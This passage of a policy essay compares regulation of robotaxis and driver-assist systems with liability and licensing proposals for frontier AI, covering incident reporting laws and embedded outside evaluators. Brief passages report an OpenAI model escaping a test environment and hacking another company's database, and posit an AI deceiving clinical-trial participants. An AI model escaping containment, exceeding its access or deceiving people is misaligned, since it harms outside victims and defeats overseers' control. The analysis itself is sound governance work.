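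But the update did not necessarily make the cars safe. Krisher (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, that by May 2024 NHTSA was asking Tesla about 20 crashes that had happened since the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars could still be an improvement, but judging that would require mileage and a comparison group. The defect was also harder to correct than Waymo's, because it involved how people behave when a car does most of the driving. Another remedy, under Wansley's third measure, would have been to limit Autopilot to the roads it could handle until Tesla had shown that the new controls worked.

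### What Cruise did not disclose

Monitoring depends on companies telling the truth, and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave an incomplete account of a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her underneath. Cruise described the first collisions to regulators and the public but did not mention the dragging.

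When California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned the full story, it suspended Cruise's permits, citing both the safety of the vehicles and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise also paid a federal fine of $1.5 million, about 1% of the current maximum for a series of reporting violations. General Motors shut the company down in December 2024.

The fine was trivial for a company of that size, but losing its permits stopped its business in the state. This suggests that a reporting duty works best when the regulator can also take vehicles off the road. Telematics would help too, if the law specifies which data a car must keep and send. Smith and Wansley note that companies otherwise generally decide this for themselves, and may do so strategically.

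### Approval before sale

Critics of NHTSA's strategy think it starts too late. The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes Yacoub's argument for checking cars before they reach the market, since NHTSA can recall an unsafe vehicle only after people have begun to drive it. European regulators already approve vehicles before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

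The death of Elaine Herzberg supports Yacoub's side. An Uber test vehicle killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber more about how it monitored its drivers and kept them from becoming complacent. Regulators could have asked about this before the first test drive, without any crash data.

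California does screen companies in advance. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and it can consider a company's record at one stage when deciding whether to allow the next. A company must also show that it could pay a $5 million judgment, which partly addresses the problem of start-ups with too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Yet Cruise obtained all three permits. The state made Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck in 2023, but a Cruise car still dragged a pedestrian afterward.

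Prior approval therefore seems well suited to checking what a regulator can see in advance, such as operator training, insurance and cybersecurity. It is much less able to find rare driving errors. Fatal crashes are so uncommon that a company would have to drive several hundred million miles before its fatality record meant much, and no regulator could demand that of a small test fleet. The two approaches can work together, and California's permits partly combine them. The weak point of California's system is that a company no longer has to report its crashes or mileage to the state once it has a deployment permit.

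Another option is federal rules that adapt to crash data. If several cars hit roadwork barriers at night, NHTSA could add that situation to a set of simulations that every company's software must pass. A crash involving one company's car would then help protect other companies' passengers, whereas a recall binds only the company with the defect. But each new test would normally need a rulemaking. Unless Congress provided a faster procedure, the rules would fall behind the software, for the reasons Wansley gave in 2016.

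### The political window

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley argue that fleets are easier to regulate than ordinary drivers, at least before the industry becomes entrenched. New burdens on drivers are unpopular because about 92% of American households have a motor vehicle. A few fleet owners have fewer votes and can handle complicated rules more easily. Smith and Wansley expect regulators to lose this advantage as the technology spreads. They point to Uber and Lyft, which encouraged customers to lobby state politicians for laws that overrode local regulation.

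Tesla's recall supports the point about fleets, since Autopilot had reached about two million cars before Tesla recalled it. Smith and Wansley also worry that fleets could become too powerful. Large networks have lower costs and shorter waits, so one or two companies may come to dominate. In late 2025, Waymo already had 22% of the market for app-based rides within San Francisco. Riders can now use a taxi, a bus or their own car if prices rise, but they would have less choice if robotaxis replaced these alternatives. Competition may also help safety, because separately developed systems could eventually back each other up.

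Regulators can supervise an industry more easily when it has only a few companies, but they may also find it harder to resist those companies' influence. Tal Zarsky, reviewing the article for Jotwell in April 2026, suggested that it might already be too late to block that influence, because the leading robotaxi companies have ties to some of the largest technology firms.

States have so far exercised much of the control that NHTSA lacks, but that may change. NHTSA says its policy aims partly to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. In Congress, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act seeks consistent vehicle safety rules across all states. The American Trucking Associations backed it in August 2026 (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Uniform rules for how vehicles are built could still let states decide who may run a driverless fleet.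 If a law removed that power, California could no longer use permits as it did against Cruise, and NHTSA would need a comparable way to stop a company quickly.

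## Liability and licensing proposals for AI compared with Wansley's approach

Wansley's list of publications up to mid-2026 contains no proposal for regulating AI in general, so applying his ideas to it is an inference. Other legal scholars have made such proposals, many of them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these scholars would rely mainly on lawsuits after a model does harm, and others want companies to get approval before they release it.

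### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for frontier AI. When a driver hits someone, a court applying negligence asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but doesn't consider whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company ran the standard safety tests, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil would add training and deploying frontier models to the list.

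Strict liability alone cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He would therefore charge companies for catastrophic risk in advance. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the victims would receive punitive damages on top of their ordinary compensation. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for one victim's share:

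S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the victim's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, meaning their probability times their size.
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
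- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim suffered a hundredth of the actual harm, so each gets a hundredth of the $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages. If one victim's injury were only half as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, that victim would get $10 million.

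The example divides N by the actual harm, which works only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was 10%, the developer would pay $2 billion one time in ten, or $200 million on average, for a risk worth $2 billion. To charge the full amount, the court would have to award $20 billion, twice what Weil thinks insurers will cover.

Weil accepts that his scheme needs many "warning shots", or small harms that reveal a larger danger. Punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one if there were 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only ten times the largest insurable one if there were ten. If warning shots prove rare, he would consider requiring approval before release. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards far above the victim's compensation (here, 200 times). Weil would prefer legislatures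 to change these rules and to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence instead. Frontier models benefit many people who never pay the developer. If developers must pay for all the harm but cannot charge for all the benefits, they may withhold useful functions, such as tools for defending computer networks. Under negligence, a court can weigh the benefits against the harm. Negligence also covers harm from models that are stolen or that escape during internal tests, which product liability law may not cover.

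Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine to answer the usual objection that victims cannot prove what a developer did wrong. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence.

Weil would reward the wider benefits with subsidies and still make developers pay for harm. He adds that negligence law requires companies to take only well-established precautions, while strict liability gives them a reason to look for better ones. Wansley makes a similar argument for contact responsibility.

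Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes liability rules that apply only to AI. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Extra liability for the algorithm encourages employers to keep relying on the supervisor, who may be worse. It also favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and audits. Lyons would apply existing law and refuse to accept "the AI did it" as a defense. Dickinson makes a similar case for general law over new AI statutes.

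Lyons's argument also applies to contact responsibility. But Lyons points out that companies can test, audit and improve AI systems in ways that people generally cannot, which is a reason to expect more of those companies.

### Approval before release

Matthew Scherer proposed a mild form of licensing in 2016, the same year as Wansley's experimentalist model. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban any. Companies would face only negligence claims over certified systems. Ramakrishnan notes that uncertified systems would ordinarily be subject to strict liability, so companies would have to pay for any harm those systems caused. This would give companies a reason to show the agency their evidence.

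Scherer worried that people could develop AI in scattered places with little visible equipment, which would make it hard to regulate. This concern applies less to frontier models, because a handful of companies build them with computing power from a few large suppliers.

Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), arguing that a federal agency should set standards for algorithms and approve the most dangerous ones before companies can sell them. Tutt reasoned that courts would struggle to trace harm from complex algorithms and assign responsibility for it. The comparison with drugs makes sense in that trials can show whether a drug is safe even when nobody understands how it works. But a drug trial tests one use at a known dose, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks.

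In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered licenses for frontier models as one way to enforce safety standards. They argued for acting early because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and copies can spread quickly. A developer would assess the risks and let outsiders check the assessment before deciding whether to release the model.

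Weil objects that no regulator can write rules that would make such models safe, because nobody knows how to do it. That is a good argument against a fixed checklist, but also a reason to refuse a license. Weil's own insurance requirement would work much like a private licensing system, since a company could not deploy its model unless it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover the risk itself.

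Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes a more basic criticism in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. She argues that risk regulation suits harms that are widespread and hard to trace, but that it aims only to improve AI systems, on the assumption that people should build and use them. Wansley's experiments have a similar limit, as he acknowledged in 2016. An experiment could measure how often facial recognition misidentifies people without settling whether the police should scan crowds at all.

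*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that agencies keep revising their rules as they learn more. For extreme risks, it advises them to specify the risks and plan for various scenarios in advance. Wansley also wants regulators to learn as they go, but he is less confident that they can tighten a weak rule later because of his theory of entrenchment.

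The proposals differ on four practical points.

| | Who produces safety information | Who pays when fault is unclear | When restrictions apply | Who judges the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wansley, on driving | Companies, mainly through crash reports | The company whose vehicle made contact | Mostly after release | NHTSA |
| Weil | Companies, to satisfy insurers | The developer | Before release, if nobody will cover the risk | Insurers, then juries |
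| Ramakrishnan | Companies, under outside supervision | The developer, if a jury infers carelessness from a malfunction | Before harm occurs | Officials or independent experts |
| Lyons | Whoever must do so under general law | Whoever is liable under general law | Mostly after harm | Courts |
| Scherer | Companies seeking certification | The company, if its system is uncertified | Before release, but optional | A new agency |
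| Tutt, and Anderljung and colleagues | Companies seeking approval | Mostly a matter for other law | Before release | A government agency |

### Harm without a crash

Contact responsibility works because everyone can see which vehicles touched. AI harms are more varied. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) lists misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. Few of these have an obvious equivalent of contact. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 5% more applicants from one group, the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions, so no single applicant can tell whether they were rejected because of bias.

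Even when the victim and the chatbot are known, the cause of the harm may be unclear. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot. Chat records can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether he would have lived without it. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was responsible.

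Some security incidents are more like car crashes. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database, and the victim published a technical timeline. Wansley's reasoning suggests making the developer pay whenever its model breaks into someone else's computer, even if the victim's security was poor. But that rule would not help if a terrorist combined advice from several models to build a weapon.

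Several companies may also share responsibility for one harm, as when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil would let the victim sue any company whose part was abnormally dangerous, and in most states the companies could then divide the cost among themselves. A robotaxi company usually controls the whole service, so Wansley has less need to say how companies should share liability.

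Liability also works against disclosure when harms are hidden. People hit by a robotaxi know what injured them, but people harmed by a model may find out only if the developer investigates. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or to hire independent investigators, but doubts that this would be enough.

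He used to be more optimistic about tort law. In 2024 he argued that it was a better basis for AI policy than detailed regulation, which he thought might be premature. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that it is urgent to regulate before harm occurs.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so Wansley's idea of restricting a driving system until the developer has safer code could work well for such models. If criminals began using a model to break into hospital computers, the developer could block that use immediately and lift the block after testing a fix.

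Once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and modify them, and an order to the company doesn't affect the copies. Lemley and Wansley (2024), in a draft of *Coopting Disruption*, report that developers had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 more than 100 million times and made over 16,000 models from it. By contrast, Tesla could remotely update almost all the cars in its Autopilot recall. A regulator that wants to restrict an open model therefore has to act before its release. Weil, too, thinks open models may need direct regulation.

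A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the OpenAI incident, because the model was still in testing. California's permits for self-driving cars are a better guide because they cover testing too.

Catastrophic risks are even harder to address with Wansley's approach. He left them out of his 2016 model, and his later approach depends on learning from many smaller crashes. An AI model may help someone start a pandemic without first causing smaller accidents that regulators could learn from. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

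Part of the experimentalist model might still work. Researchers could give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each does on harmless laboratory tasks. That would measure how much the AI model helps without exposing anyone to the danger. A regulator could delay the AI model's release until the results were in.

### What AI companies have to report

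California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

These laws cover much less than NHTSA's crash reporting, which includes many minor crashes of automated vehicles. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A law aimed at such rare events produces few reports of the small incidents that reveal a pattern, and Weil's near-miss lawsuits depend on such incidents too.

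The penalties are also far below NHTSA's maximum of about $139 million. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unclear how well the Act works for frontier models.

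### Can anyone outside the companies judge the evidence?

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that AI companies have most of the expertise. Weil concludes that liability should push those companies to use it, while Ramakrishnan thinks outsiders must be able to check the companies' work. AI Frontiers questions whether state governments have the technical skill to do that checking and warns of a shortage of qualified independent auditors.

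AI companies have begun to give outside experts inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

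Outsiders can find things that a company's public statements leave out. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. METR also thought, partly because of examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

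But the companies chose to admit these assessors. Ramakrishnan points out that evaluators who depend on a company for access have a strong reason not to upset it, and that many of them used to work at the leading AI companies and may still own shares. NHTSA can demand information even if a carmaker doesn't cooperate, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. It may be best to combine the assessors' expertise with a regulator's legal powers.

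### AI companies that ask for regulation

Wansley's 2016 theory suggests regulating an industry while it is politically weak, but AI start-ups became tied to powerful companies early. The draft of *Coopting Disruption* calls AI the clearest case of large technology firms absorbing a potential threat. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google committed $6 billion to Anthropic in 2023.

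Lemley and Wansley also note in the draft that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Apple and the president of Microsoft have called for AI regulation. They think this is partly posturing, but they also see a commercial motive. Rules can lock in the kind of product that established companies already sell, and start-ups find it harder to pay for compliance. In the published *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley (2025) want to ensure that incumbents can't use regulation to undercut competitors.

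The draft accepts that some regulation of companies' conduct is necessary, so it isn't a case against AI safety rules. But it weakens Wansley's 2016 argument that incumbents might prefer to buy their way into a new market rather than block start-ups with a moratorium. With Lemley, he treats that buying as a harm in itself. A licensing system could make the problem worse if only the largest companies could afford to apply.

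SB 53 partly avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company could build a dangerous model. Lawfare describes a similar problem with rules that cover only models above a fixed size, because new designs may make smaller models dangerous.

It may not be too late to regulate, because AI companies, though powerful, do not always get their way. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked many state AI rules for ten years, but the ban did not become law. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, and almost 150 became law. But many of these laws address narrow problems such as deepfakes, so they are weak evidence that a legislature could still pass a strict licensing law over the largest developers' objections.
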